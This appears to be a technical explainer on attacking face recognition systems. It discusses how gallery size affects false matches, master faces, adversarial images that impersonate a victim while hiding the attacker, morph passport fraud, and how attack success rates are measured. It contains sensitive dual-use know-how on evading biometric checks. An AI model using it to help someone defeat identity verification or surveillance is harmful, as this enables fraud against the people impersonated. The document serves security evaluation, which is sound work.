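FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

When FMR is much smaller than 1/N, this is close to N × FMR. The middle columns of the table use an FMR of one in a million.

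| People in the gallery | N × FMR | FPIR from the full formula | FMR needed to keep FPIR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | one in a million |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.0% | one in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% | one in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% | one in a billion |

The approximation breaks down in the last row because some searches return several wrong names, and FPIR counts each search only once.

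Real systems already work at such rates. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the gallery held 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people, and 331,254 searches for people outside it involved 8.6 trillion comparisons. An FPIR of 0.25% meant 828 false positives, or about one for every 10 billion comparisons.

A threshold this strict also misses more enrolled people, as in the mugshot searches described earlier. Twins and lookalikes can score higher than genuine pairs with an old or poor photograph, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also rejects some genuine pairs.

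### Matching one person, anyone or no one

The effect of a larger gallery depends on whom the attacker needs to match or avoid matching. An impersonator must match one named person, while an intruder at an office door can match anyone enrolled. Someone evading a watchlist camera must avoid matching anyone on the list.

With 1,000 people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a stranger who makes no effort to fool the system has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a particular enrolled person and a 0.1% chance of matching anyone. If the gallery grows to a million people and the threshold stays the same, the first chance does not change, but the second rises to 63%. A person on the watchlist who avoided matching their own reference would then probably still set off an alert under someone else's name.

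If the operator instead cuts the FMR to one in a billion, the chance of matching anyone in the gallery returns to 0.1%, so the larger gallery no longer helps the casual intruder. The chance of matching the named person falls a thousandfold.

Durbet and Lafourcade (2024), in *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, convert these chances into numbers of attempts. They assume an attacker who submits a different face each time and learns only whether it matched. The median number of attempts needed to match anyone in a gallery of N people is about 0.693 / (N × FMR). At an FMR of one in a million, that is about 693 attempts for a gallery of 1,000 people and about 693,000 for one named person.

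Durbet and Lafourcade conclude that current biometric systems are not accurate enough to resist an attacker who can succeed by matching anyone in the database, even a small one. But they use a cryptographic standard of security, under which an attacker should need about 2^128 guesses, and they allow unlimited attempts. These assumptions make sense if the attacker has stolen the database and can test guesses on their own computer, but they are too strict for a door that locks after five failures.

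Enrolled people can also match one another. A gallery of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so at an FMR of one in a million, a gallery of about 1,180 people has an even chance of containing at least one matching pair. Researchers call this the biometric birthday problem. Either member of such a pair could pass for the other without a disguise, but could not choose whom to impersonate.

For a prepared attacker, the distance to the threshold matters more than the odds. Suppose strangers' embeddings point in random directions in 512 dimensions. As in the verification example, the attacker's photograph scores 0.7 against their own reference and 0 against the chosen victim's. The operator sets the threshold to give an FPIR of 0.1%.

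| | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Shortest move to match the named victim | 12° | 15° |
| Shortest move to match the most similar person enrolled | 4° | 3° |
| Shortest move for a listed person to escape their own reference | 32° | 29° |

With the larger gallery, the impersonator has to move three degrees further and the dodger three degrees less. The task becomes slightly easier for an attacker who can match anyone, even though the operator has raised the threshold, because the most similar of a million strangers is already closer to the attacker than the most similar of a thousand. However, the attacker has to find out who the closest stranger is to use this advantage.

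These shifts are small because random directions almost never produce high scores. Real people include twins and lookalikes, so a real threshold usually has to rise further as the gallery grows, which makes both shifts larger.

### A gallery of 420 passengers

In aircraft boarding, an impostor can succeed by matching anyone in the gallery. In late 2018, the United States began a pilot in which passengers look into a camera instead of showing a boarding pass. The system searches a gallery of the people expected on that flight. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) used real border photographs to simulate 567 such flights, each with 420 passengers. They set the threshold for an FPIR of one in 3,333, which corresponds to an FMR of about one in 1.4 million.

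A stowaway can board by matching any of the 420 passengers, and so "has N opportunities", as Grother and colleagues put it. During visits to airports in 2019, one of the researchers saw a camera accidentally capture airline staff near the gate and match them to passengers. Airlines usually count the people on board, which may expose a stowaway who got past the camera.

Someone who wants to overstay a visa has a harder task. They could send a confederate to board in their place so that the records show the visa holder leaving the country, but the system must match the confederate to that visa holder. A match to any other passenger would create the wrong record. The study therefore considers this kind of search more secure against a confederate without a disguise. A mask of the visa holder's face would improve the odds, and a confederate whom the camera rejects can still ask airline staff to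 check their documents by hand.

Grother and colleagues also simulated an airport checkpoint with 42,000 people enrolled. If the operator kept the threshold from the 420-person gallery, the formula gives an FPIR of about 3%, so one stranger in 34 would get through. Keeping the FPIR at one in 3,333 requires an FMR of about one in 140 million. The table shows how many enrolled travellers the search missed at that FPIR when each had one stored photograph.

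| Algorithm | Year submitted | Missed, 420 people | Missed, 42,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWalk | 2021 | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| VisionLabs-10 | 2021 | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Canon | 2020 | 0.30% | 1.79% |
| Microsoft-6 | 2018 | 0.71% | 3.21% |
| Neurotechnology-7 | 2019 | 2.02% | 31.93% |

All these travellers were trying to be recognised, but on a watchlist of the same size, the same misses would let listed people pass without a disguise. The choice of algorithm matters more to a dodger than the size of the gallery. A hundredfold larger gallery made little difference with the best algorithms, but the weakest one in the table failed to recognise nearly a third of enrolled people.

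The study gives one in 10,000 as a conventional FPIR for access control and warns that at lower rates impostors will switch to active attacks, such as masks.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula treats the comparisons in a search as independent, although they all use the same probe. Some people, whom biometrics researchers call wolves, match unusually many others. Suppose a system searches a 1,000-person gallery a million times at an FMR of one in a million, producing about 1,000 false matches. If each false match occurs in a different search, the FPIR is 0.1%. If they are concentrated in 100 searches that each return ten wrong people, the FPIR is 0.01%.

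If false matches are not independent, a stranger's chance of matching someone could lie anywhere between FMR and N × FMR. When false matches cluster, the average search is less likely to produce one than the formula predicts, but a few faces are much more likely than others to match strangers. An intruder who can succeed by matching anyone in the gallery would look for those faces.

The formula also uses one FMR for everybody, although people of the same sex, age group and region of origin falsely match one another more often. NIST therefore gives a version for separate groups. For a person from group i, the FPIR is roughly the number of enrolled people in group j times the FMR between i and j, summed over every group j in the gallery.

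In NIST's March 2025 results, the FMR was about one in 50 for the older West African women and one in 15,000 for the Eastern European men. If a watchlist held 100 people from the searched person's own group, the formula would give an FPIR of 87% for the women and 0.7% for the men. At that threshold, a listed woman who did not match her own reference would very probably match someone else's.

Such clustering is likely on a flight because passengers often come from the same part of the world, so Grother and colleagues built each simulated flight from a single region. False positive rates were two or three times higher for women than for men, and commonly about ten times higher for Asian women than for European men. A stowaway's chances therefore depend on who the other passengers are as well as how many there are.

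Some algorithms do not follow the formula. Most search a gallery by making N separate comparisons, but NIST notes that a significant minority use another method. Some of these adjust scores to the gallery's size, so FPIR hardly changes as N grows and the operator doesn't need to choose a new threshold for a larger gallery.

Dodgers keep their advantage under this adjustment, because it lowers scores where an operator would otherwise raise the threshold. NEC-3 and Idemia's algorithms both adjust scores this way. In the travel simulations, NEC-3 still missed 1.78% of people in the large gallery, compared with 1.29% in the small one. Idemia-8 missed 0.49%, compared with 0.15%. These increases are modest, but the adjustment may not be the reason, because both algorithms also have unusually flat error curves.

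### Master faces

If some faces naturally match many people, an attacker might be able to construct one that matches even more. Researchers call such an image a master face. The idea came from fingerprint recognition, where phones with small sensors compare only part of a print. A master face is useful to an attacker who can succeed by matching anyone, or who has a few tries at an account and doesn't know what its owner looks like.

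*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) reported that a single artificial face could, in some cases, match more than 20% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. The threshold was set for an FMR of one in 1,000, so an ordinary face would match about 0.1% of strangers. A follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), reported a three-dimensional face that matched more than 32% of the people in another collection.

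In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggested that master faces come from crowded regions of the embedding space, where a network places many different people close together. When they simulated presenting the faces to a camera, the faces generally still matched several people.

In 2023, Nazari and colleagues matched 57% to 58.5% of their test identities with nine images, compared with about 44% for nine images from earlier work. The nine newer images all looked like the same person, whom the attacker could choose. The researchers had full access to FaceNet, the 2015 network they attacked.

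Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, objected that the earlier studies had used old networks and small test sets, and had usually tested the faces on the network they were built for. They tested the published master faces on six newer networks and three larger collections of photographs. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, compared with the 17% to 22% first reported. The master faces' scores were similar to those of ordinary strangers.

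This is strong evidence that a master face made for an old network does not work on a new one. It does not show whether anyone could make master faces for the new networks. Terhörst and colleagues acknowledge that the team behind the 20% result never claimed that its faces would work on other networks.

They also estimated the largest share of people that one face could match if a network separated everybody perfectly. In their example, the share falls from 12.5% in two dimensions to 7.5% in three, and they extrapolate that it becomes negligible in the hundreds of dimensions that real networks use. But such a network would have no crowded regions, so the calculation cannot show how crowded a real network's regions are.

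*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* reopened the dispute in August 2026. Its attacker doesn't know who is enrolled or what the threshold is, and gets only 5 to 30 tries, each of which the system answers with "accept" or "reject". But the attacker can buy access to the same commercial comparison service that the target system uses, and build master faces for it. The table gives success rates at an FMR of one in 10,000, for targets from Labeled Faces in the Wild. ElasticFace is an open-source network from 2021.

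| System | Tries | Ordinary faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% |

Master faces therefore still beat ordinary ones on modern systems, but they match a far smaller share of people than the master faces reported in 2021. The largest improvement in the study, 9.5-fold, came at an FMR of one in 100,000, where the success rate was only 0.076%. Ratios at that setting are rough because so few people are matched. In a second collection of 10,572 people, the corresponding rate was 0.040%, or about four people.

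The study partly supports Terhörst and colleagues on transfer. Five tries with master faces built on a different network succeeded against Rekognition 0.039% of the time, no better than ordinary faces. Thirty tries succeeded 0.468% of the time, which is better than ordinary faces but well below the rate for master faces made for Rekognition.

These rates are for matching a single enrolled person. If the intruder can get in by matching anyone enrolled, the same formula applies, but with the success rate of the whole set of tries in place of the FMR. At an office with 100 employees, a set of five tries against Rekognition at the same threshold would succeed 4.8% of the time with ordinary faces and about 13% with master faces. This calculation assumes the employees are a random sample of the test population.

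The researchers submitted digital images instead of holding anything up to a camera, so a real intruder would also have to get past any presentation attack detection. A guard might also notice a mismatch, because the master faces for Rekognition looked like white men, while the people they matched included women and people who were not white.

Raising the threshold only partly compensates for a larger gallery against this attack. When the FMR fell from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the success rate of 30 ordinary faces fell about tenfold, but that of 30 master faces fell only about six- or sevenfold. If an operator enrols ten times as many people and lowers the FMR from the first level to the second, an intruder with master faces is more likely to match someone than before.

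## Whether passing as someone else also hides the attacker

If a face recognition system returns a single name from a fixed list and takes Ana for Bea, it has also failed to recognise Ana. But if the system tests each reference separately against a threshold, one photograph of Ana can match both her reference and Bea's, so she can impersonate Bea without dodging.

### How one face can match two people

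If two references are at right angles, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a probe midway between them at (0.71, 0.71) scores about 0.71 with each and matches both people at any threshold up to that value. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021) explain in *Worst-Case Morphs* that for references separated by an angle θ, the midpoint scores cos(θ/2) with each, and no embedding can score higher than that with both.

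At a threshold of 0.356, each person's acceptance region has a radius of 69 degrees, so two people's regions overlap unless their references are more than 138 degrees apart. Strangers' references are usually much closer than that. At Drishti's threshold of 0.72, if two people's references are at right angles, their regions do not touch, so an attacker who passed as the other person would also be hidden.

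Kelly and colleagues tested the midpoint between two people's embeddings on three networks, using 506 pairs of similar-looking people and a false match rate below one in 1,000. The midpoint matched both people in every pair on every network. Because an embedding is not a picture, they also trained a network to generate faces whose embeddings fell close to the midpoint. To a human viewer, each face looked like only one of the two people. All the faces matched both people on the network they were built for, but at best 61% did so on ArcFace and 43% on VGG16, an older network.

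One person's face can also match another's without any attack. A NIST presentation shows two commercial algorithms matching a woman to her sister and a twin to the other twin, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people reach.

### How far the impersonator has to go

In the earlier verification example, the attacker's photograph scored 0.7 against the attacker's own reference and 0 against the victim's, and the threshold was 0.3. If the two references are at right angles, the scores change as follows.

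| Move | Size | Score with attacker | Score with victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0.70 | 0 |
| Straight towards the victim until the victim matches | 17° | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Straight towards the victim until the attacker stops matching | 65° | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Shortest move that achieves both | 31° | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The 17-degree move achieves the impersonation but barely changes the attacker's own score. An attack that only moves towards the victim must reach 65 degrees to hide the attacker, while one that also moves away from the attacker's reference needs less than half that angle.

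### Impersonations that did not hide the attacker

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested the inference in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. They used seven existing methods to alter photographs so they would match chosen victims, changing each pixel by at most 10 on the 255-point scale. They then counted how often the altered photographs failed to match the attacker at thresholds that gave an FMR of one in 1,000.

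The table gives the range across the seven methods on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The last column gives the range after the researchers added their own method, Adv-Pruning.

| Designed on → tested on | Dodging, original methods | Dodging, with Adv-Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 → IR152 | 52.4–98.9% | 100% |
| IR152 → FaceNet | 1.4–17.3% | 4.2–37.5% |
| IR152 → MobileFace | 0–1.2% | 0.3–10.6% |
| FaceNet → FaceNet | 97.5–99.8% | 99.9–100% |
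| FaceNet → IR152 | 1.6–12.2% | 3.3–20.6% |
| FaceNet → MobileFace | 0.4–9.0% | 2.7–26.2% |
| MobileFace → MobileFace | 84.9–99.7% | 100% |
| MobileFace → IR152 | 0.2–2.2% | 1.0–7.3% |
| MobileFace → FaceNet | 1.5–18.2% | 5.8–36.6% |

The altered photographs usually hid the attacker from the network used to design them, but the original methods' dodging rate on other networks was below 10% in 36 of 42 combinations.

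These rates include photographs that failed to impersonate anyone, so some of the low figures may mean that the attack had little effect on the new network. One method designed on MobileFace succeeded at impersonation 25.6% of the time on average on unseen networks, and at dodging about 10% of the time on IR152 and FaceNet. If both averages cover the same two networks, they still recognised the attacker in at least three in five successful impersonations.

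Zhou and colleagues explain this by noting that adversarial images tend to lie close to a boundary, in this case the edge of the victim's acceptance region. An attacker who knows the network can design the altered face to fall inside the victim's region and outside their own. On an unseen network the boundaries are in different places, and a face that has only just entered the victim's region is usually still inside the attacker's.

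*AdvFaceGAN* (Huang, 2025) reports how many altered faces matched the victim and how many matched both the victim and the attacker, in a test on 1,000 pairs of faces. With MI-FGSM, a standard attack, every image matched the victim on the known ArcFace network, and only 6.3% also matched the attacker. On the unseen MobileFace network, 97.6% matched the victim and 96.6% matched both, so only about one in a hundred successful impersonations hid the attacker.

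Full knowledge of the network did not by itself hide the attacker, though. Another attack, C&W, looks for a small change that reaches a set goal, which Huang put at 1.5 times the match threshold. When C&W was run with full knowledge of ArcFace, every image matched the victim but still matched the attacker too. MI-FGSM kept changing the image after it had matched the victim, whereas C&W stopped soon afterwards.

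Huang's scores also suggest that landing just inside the victim's region doesn't fully explain why the attacker remains recognisable. On MobileFace, MI-FGSM's images had average similarity scores of 0.40 with the victim and 0.44 with the attacker, both well above the threshold of about 0.21.

### The same images under two rules

Privacy tools that make a photograph match someone else's face rely on the same inference. In *MASQUE*, Kwon and Zhang (2025) tested several of these tools on networks the tools had not used. They measured dodging with a nearest-match search and with a threshold set at an FMR of 1%.

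TIP-IM, which adds faint noise, hid the owner in 66.4% of searches but only 49.6% of threshold comparisons. DiffAM, which adds make-up, did so in 58.9% of searches and 48.8% of comparisons. Recognition also failed for unaltered photographs in 17.8% of searches and 12.4% of comparisons, so ordinary errors may explain about five percentage points of each gap. The rest is consistent with the 2021 patch study, where dodging was also easier in a nearest-match search.

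Kwon and Zhang argue that privacy tools should aim directly at dodging. Their method alters a face image so that it matches another photograph of the same person less closely, without using a target identity. It succeeded about 85% of the time under both rules.

The inference still appears in newer work. *Flux-Guard* (2026), another privacy method, aims for an image that is closer to the target than to its owner, and for verification it requires the target's score to reach the threshold. At a threshold of 0.356, an image that scored 0.5 with the target and 0.4 with its owner would meet both conditions and still match its owner. *Adv-TGD*, by contrast, adds a separate loss term to suppress resemblance to the source.

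### Pursuing both goals at once

The obvious remedy is to put both goals into one formula. Zhou and colleagues start from

loss = λ × impersonation loss + dodging loss,

where a larger λ gives more weight to resembling the victim. The two terms can call for opposite changes to the same pixels, so improving one result tends to worsen the other. For the method designed on MobileFace, the combined loss raised dodging from 2.2% to 3.9% on IR152 and from 18.2% to 26.5% on FaceNet, while impersonation stayed at about 26%.

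Adv-Pruning tries to reduce the conflict between impersonation and dodging by using different pixels for each. It first optimises the combined loss, then resets the smallest pixel changes to zero and replaces them with changes that favour dodging. Resetting the smallest 20% of changes lowered the impersonation rate only from 26.0% to 25.4%, whereas resetting a random 20% lowered it to 15.1%.

With the full method, the dodging rate reached 7.3% on IR152 and 36.4% on FaceNet, with impersonation at 26.6%. Adv-Pruning raised the dodging rate in all 42 unseen combinations, often severalfold, but the highest rate was 37.5%, so the unseen network still recognised the attacker in most cases.

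Nazari and colleagues had already included both requirements in their 2023 definition of the "DodgePersonation" attack, which takes a set of people to match and a separate set to avoid. Ordinary dodging has nobody in the first set and one person in the second, while ordinary impersonation has the reverse. A wanted criminal who applies for a licence online, and has to pass as somebody else without being recognised, is a case with one person in each set.

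Nazari and colleagues argue that the second set is not redundant because recognition systems are imperfect, and a face that matches one person can also match others, as master faces demonstrate. This can happen even if a system never confuses two ordinary photographs, because its threshold can still allow an artificial image that falls between two people to match both.

Their experiments show a trade-off between matching some people and avoiding others. With 1,000 people to match and 500 to avoid, ten images together matched 54.7% of the first group but also 30.2% of the second. When the researchers made the search stay 3% further from the people to avoid, the figures fell to 42.3% and 3.0%.

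Small sets were much easier. With ten people to match and one to avoid, ten images matched all ten people and never matched the person to avoid. But the attacker had full access to FaceNet, and the researchers picked the person to avoid at random. A random stranger is easier to escape than the person whose photograph the attack starts from.

### When the attacker wants both matches

Huang's own method is designed to produce a double match. In the scenario, an attendance system lets employees submit their own photographs, and a dishonest employee submits one altered to match both the employee and an outsider. The system accepts it because it resembles the employee's existing photographs. The outsider can then pass as the employee, who can still get in as usual.

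AdvFaceGAN therefore rewards resemblance to both people. In one comparison, adding the reward for resembling the source lowered average similarity to the target by 2.7 points but raised similarity to the source by 9.1 points. Huang tested the finished images on three commercial services, at two of the thresholds the services recommend.

| Service | Matched target, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Matched both, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Matched target, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Matched both, FMR 1 in 10,000 |
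|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 93.5% | 89.6% | 79.3% | 62.1% |
| Tencent | 88.2% | 80.3% | 76.5% | 58.4% |
| Face++ | 95.3% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 68.3% |

The stricter threshold reduced double matches more than it reduced impersonation, as expected when the overlap between two regions shrinks. On Aliyun, 96% of the successful impersonations were double matches at the lenient threshold and 78% at the strict one. Raising the threshold makes this fraud harder, but an impersonator who still succeeds is more likely to be hidden as well.

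Passport fraud with a morph, an image blended from two faces, relies on the same overlap. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) describes an accomplice with no criminal record who uses a morph to obtain a genuine passport, and a criminal who then travels on that passport. The image that matches both people is now the reference rather than the probe, but swapping the two doesn't change the score. Modern networks remain vulnerable to morphs. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports that morphs from one tool matched both people about 96% of the time as digital files and 97% after printing and scanning.

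### What a double match costs the attacker

Suppose an attacker's altered face scores 0.45 against the victim's reference and 0.40 against the attacker's own, and the threshold is 0.356. In verification under the victim's name, the system accepts the face and never calculates the 0.40, so someone who only wants to unlock the victim's phone doesn't need to dodge.

In a search, the second score matters if the attacker is in the gallery. A system that reports everyone above the threshold returns both names, while one that reports only its best candidate returns the victim's. Returning only the victim's name hides the attacker's identity but may still raise an alert. At a threshold of 0.42, both systems would return only the victim's name.

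An investigative search is riskier for the attacker, because the attacker's name is likely to appear near the top of the list along with the impersonated person's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) that an observer could identify the owner of a protected photograph by looking at the two most similar identities. If the alteration is faint, a human reviewer can do this more easily, because the face in the photograph still looks like the attacker's.

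An image used to open a door under the victim's name could later be searched against a police database. Being recognised as themselves could have legal consequences for attackers, so Zhou and colleagues expect them to want both to pass as the victim and to avoid being identified.

A search can also expose a morph, a photograph that blends two people's faces. In 2022, NIST tested whether a morph submitted by an applicant could be detected by searching a database with one genuine photograph per person. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 genuine photographs, the most accurate methods detected 74% of morphs when both people were in the database and 65% when only the applicant was. At a rate of one in 100, they detected 92% and 77%.

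## How attack success is counted

Attack studies usually report the share of images or video frames in which an attack worked. But a real attempt to get through a door or past a camera can involve many frames. An impersonator at a door may need only one accepted frame, while a person avoiding a watchlist must escape recognition in every frame the system checks.

### From one frame to a whole visit

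Let p be the chance that an attack works in one frame. Suppose for now that frames are independent, so the result in one frame tells nothing about the next. An impersonation fails in all k frames with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A dodge has to work in all k frames, which happens with probability

p^k.

In the 2016 eyeglass experiment by Sharif and colleagues, the weakest impersonation worked in 16.13% of images, and one of the dodges worked in 97.22%. The formulas give:

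| Independent frames | At least one impersonation | Unbroken dodging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 87% |
| 10 | 83% | 75% |
| 20 | 97% | 57% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 6% |

From the ninth frame on, the weak impersonation has better odds than the strong dodge.

The result also depends on how many matching frames the system requires before it acts. If the door opens only after three matches in ten frames, the impersonator's chance falls from 83% to 21%. If the watchlist system raises an alert only after three matches in a hundred frames, the dodger's chance rises from 6% to 47%.

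Projecting a success rate over many frames is unreliable when the rate comes from a small sample. Sharif and colleagues took 30 to 50 images per session, and a rate of 97.22% is consistent with 35 successes in 36 images. With one failure in 36, the true dodging rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 99.9%. The chance of dodging recognition in all of a hundred frames could then be anywhere from practically zero to 93%.

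### Why frames are not independent

At 30 frames a second, ten frames cover a third of a second. The light, the pose and the pattern barely change in that time, so if one frame fails, the next probably will too. The images in the eyeglass study have a similar problem, because each set shows one person in one session, in steady indoor light.

Suppose an impersonator's glasses work in 30% of frames on the half of visits when the light suits them, and in 2% of frames on the other half. The average is still 16%, but the chance of at least one success in ten frames is now 97% on good visits and 18% on bad ones, or 58% overall instead of 83%. In the extreme case, the glasses work in every frame on 16% of visits and in none on the rest, so extra frames don't help. For a dodger, similar clustering could raise the chance of avoiding a match in all of a hundred frames from 6% to as much as 97%.

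Counting frames can also overstate how well dodging works. If a pattern fails whenever its wearer turns to one side, and this happens in three of every hundred frames on each walk past the camera, dodging works in 97% of frames but fails on every walk. Telling these cases apart requires counting success per walk.

The formulas are even less suitable for attacks that alter each photograph separately. In *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020) altered photographs to fool a classifier with 2,622 names, and limited the typical change per pixel to 2 on the 255-point scale. When they tailored the change to a single photograph, 39.9% of impersonations succeeded. When the same change had to work on two photographs of the attacker, 2.28% succeeded, and with three, only 0.6%. If success on each photograph had been independent,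 these last two rates would have been 16% and 6%.

Getting through a door would not require a match on every photograph, so the 0.6% understates an impersonator's chances there. But the 39.9% does not describe a worn attack, because a printed pattern can't change from frame to frame.

### How NIST scores a whole video

Many systems follow a person through the video instead of deciding frame by frame, and may pick the clearest frames or combine several into one template. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes a test that leaves this choice to the software and scores the final result. The test records a miss only if no search from the whole video returns the enrolled person at or above the threshold.

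In one of NIST's examples, the software loses track of a woman called Marcia and picks her up again, so it runs three searches. Her scores are 1.626, 2.798 and 4.498, and the threshold is 4.0. Two of the three searches miss her, but NIST counts her as correctly identified. The dodging rate would be 67% if counted per search and zero if counted per video.

Between 2015 and 2024, the lowest miss rate per person fell from 35% to 5% on an airport concourse and from 62% to 20% in news footage of celebrities. The evaluation did not cover evasion, so these rates are for people moving about normally. A dodging attack on the news footage would have to push the miss rate above 20% to show any effect.

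### Attempt limits and rates of zero

The impersonation with a 16% success rate would have a 59% chance of unlocking a phone that asks for a passcode after five failures, if the attempts were independent. Sharif and colleagues judged that one success in six might be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts, but perhaps not against a system that limits them.

Repeating an attack does not help if its true success rate is zero. The same impersonation never succeeded when success required a probability above 0.85, so the formula gives zero for any number of tries. The true rate may still have been above zero. The 16.13% figure is consistent with 5 successes in 31 images, and no successes in 31 images rules out only true rates above about 9%. At 9%, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 60% of the time. The true rate was probably much lower than 9%, because the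 classifier gave the target an average probability of only 0.33.

A series of attempts can also count as one success. Sharif and colleagues' impersonation searches on Face++ all succeeded, but they took an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair of people, so only about 0.7% to 4% of individual queries succeeded. A limit of five attempts would have stopped a typical search, but Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month.

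### Different thresholds for the two goals

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, attacked three online services with photographs altered without querying those services. They used a lower threshold for dodging than for impersonation.

| Service | Dodging: score below | Dodging success | Impersonation: score above | Impersonation success |
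|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorReco | 0.75 | 98% | 0.80 | 74% |
| FaceVisa | 0.64 | 96% | 0.74 | 85% |
| Face++ | 0.623 | 95% | 0.691 | 69% |

A score of 0.77 on ColorReco would count as a failure for both dodging and impersonation, which can't happen in a system with one threshold. If both goals used the higher threshold, the impersonation success rate would stay the same and the dodging rate could only rise, so dodging would still be easier. If both used the lower threshold, the impersonation rate could only rise, but we can't tell by how much from the published rates.

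Two other rules made dodging harder. Tang and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if the system detected no face, even when the attacker was trying to dodge, and they compared each altered photograph with its original. Each rate is based on only ten people or ten pairs, with ten attempts each, so one unusually easy case could change it by up to 10 percentage points.

### Different limits on the alteration

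A digital attack normally has a budget, the most it may change any pixel. In *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022) allowed a change of 8 on the 255-point scale for dodging but 16 for impersonation. They designed the attacks on one ArcFace network and tested them on three others. Their best method succeeded in 85.2% to 99.4% of dodging attempts and 63.0% to 84.2% of impersonation attempts.

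Dodging therefore succeeded more often than impersonation with half the budget. A larger budget cannot make the best possible dodge worse, so equal budgets would probably have shown a wider gap. The unequal budgets did not undermine the study's purpose, which was to compare attack methods under the same goal, but they matter when comparing dodging rates with impersonation rates. The RobFR benchmark of 2020 avoided this problem by measuring the smallest change that reversed each decision.

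### Easy victims and abandoned ones

An impersonation rate depends heavily on who the victims are. With the typical change limited to 1.5, Li and colleagues found that impersonation succeeded against 10.4% of randomly chosen victims. When the attackers and victims were all young white men, it succeeded against 25.65%.

The success rate also depends on who the attacker is. At a limit of 2, the actress Abbie Cornish could pass for 58% of the other people on the list, while the composer A. R. Rahman could pass for only 6.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the list contained more white people than people of other races.

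Researchers can also raise the reported success rate by replacing a victim after an attack fails, as in the 2019 follow-up to the eyeglass study. If the ten abandoned victims in that study are included with a success rate of zero, the average impersonation rate falls from 68% to 37%.

### Top rank or high score

In the 2016 study, the impersonation of Colin Powell succeeded in one image in six if success meant that the classifier ranked Powell first, and in none if it meant that Powell's probability reached the threshold of 0.90. His average probability was 0.08.

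Whether the goal is impersonation or dodging can change the success rate even more. Li and colleagues took 10,000 images that had succeeded as impersonations on one network and tested them on another, AlexNet. AlexNet identified none of them as the intended victim, so the success rate for impersonation was 0%. But it misidentified more than 50% of them, which counts as success for dodging, although some of these may have been ordinary errors by AlexNet.

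### How official tests separate the goals

The testing standard from ISO/IEC gives each goal its own measure and also separates verification from identification.

| Task | Impostor, who wants a match | Concealer, who wants to avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | IAPAR: share of attacks that the system accepts | CAPRR: share of attacks that the system rejects |
| Identification | IAPIR: share in which it returns the targeted identity or, for some uses, any identity | CAPNIR: share in which it does not return the concealer's identity or, for some uses, returns nobody |

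An attack in this table can be a single attempt or a transaction of several attempts, so even a standard measure needs its unit stated. If each transaction allowed five independent attempts, the impersonation attack with a 16% success rate per attempt would have an IAPAR of 59%.

All four measures cover the whole system, including any presentation attack detection. If the detector rejects a mask at a login, that counts as a failure for an impostor but a success for a concealer. The standard's example of such a concealer is someone who is being forced to unlock a device and may want it to refuse. On the street, a concealer whose mask sets off the detector might count as a success under the CAPNIR formula and still attract a guard's attention.

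The standard also requires a separate rate for each type of mask, photograph or other attack instrument. Its example compares two detectors on ten types of attack. The first catches every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%, while the second catches 85% of every type. Despite the first detector's higher average, an attacker who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time. The standard warns that a different tester might get higher or lower rates, and that results from similar tests are not necessarily comparable.

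NIST makes the same separation in its test of attack detectors. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation and 27 of them on detecting evasion. For still images, the table gives the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm missed when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of images that contain no attack.

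| Type of attack | Missed, impersonation task | Missed, evasion task |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Printed or displayed photograph | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide its edges | 0.5% | 6% |
| "Type 4", which NIST keeps secret | 13% | 62% |

These figures are for attacks that the detector failed to notice, so the 62% is not the share of attackers who avoided recognition. An image that gets past the detector goes on to the face comparison, which may still recognise the person. Comparing the best of 82 algorithms with the best of 27 also favours the larger group, although NIST found differences between the two tasks even when the same algorithm performed both.

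The gap for Type 4 nearly disappears under NIST's other measure, which fixes the share of missed attacks at 1% and counts false alarms. The best algorithm then wrongly flagged 20% of attack-free images in the impersonation task and 19% in the evasion task.

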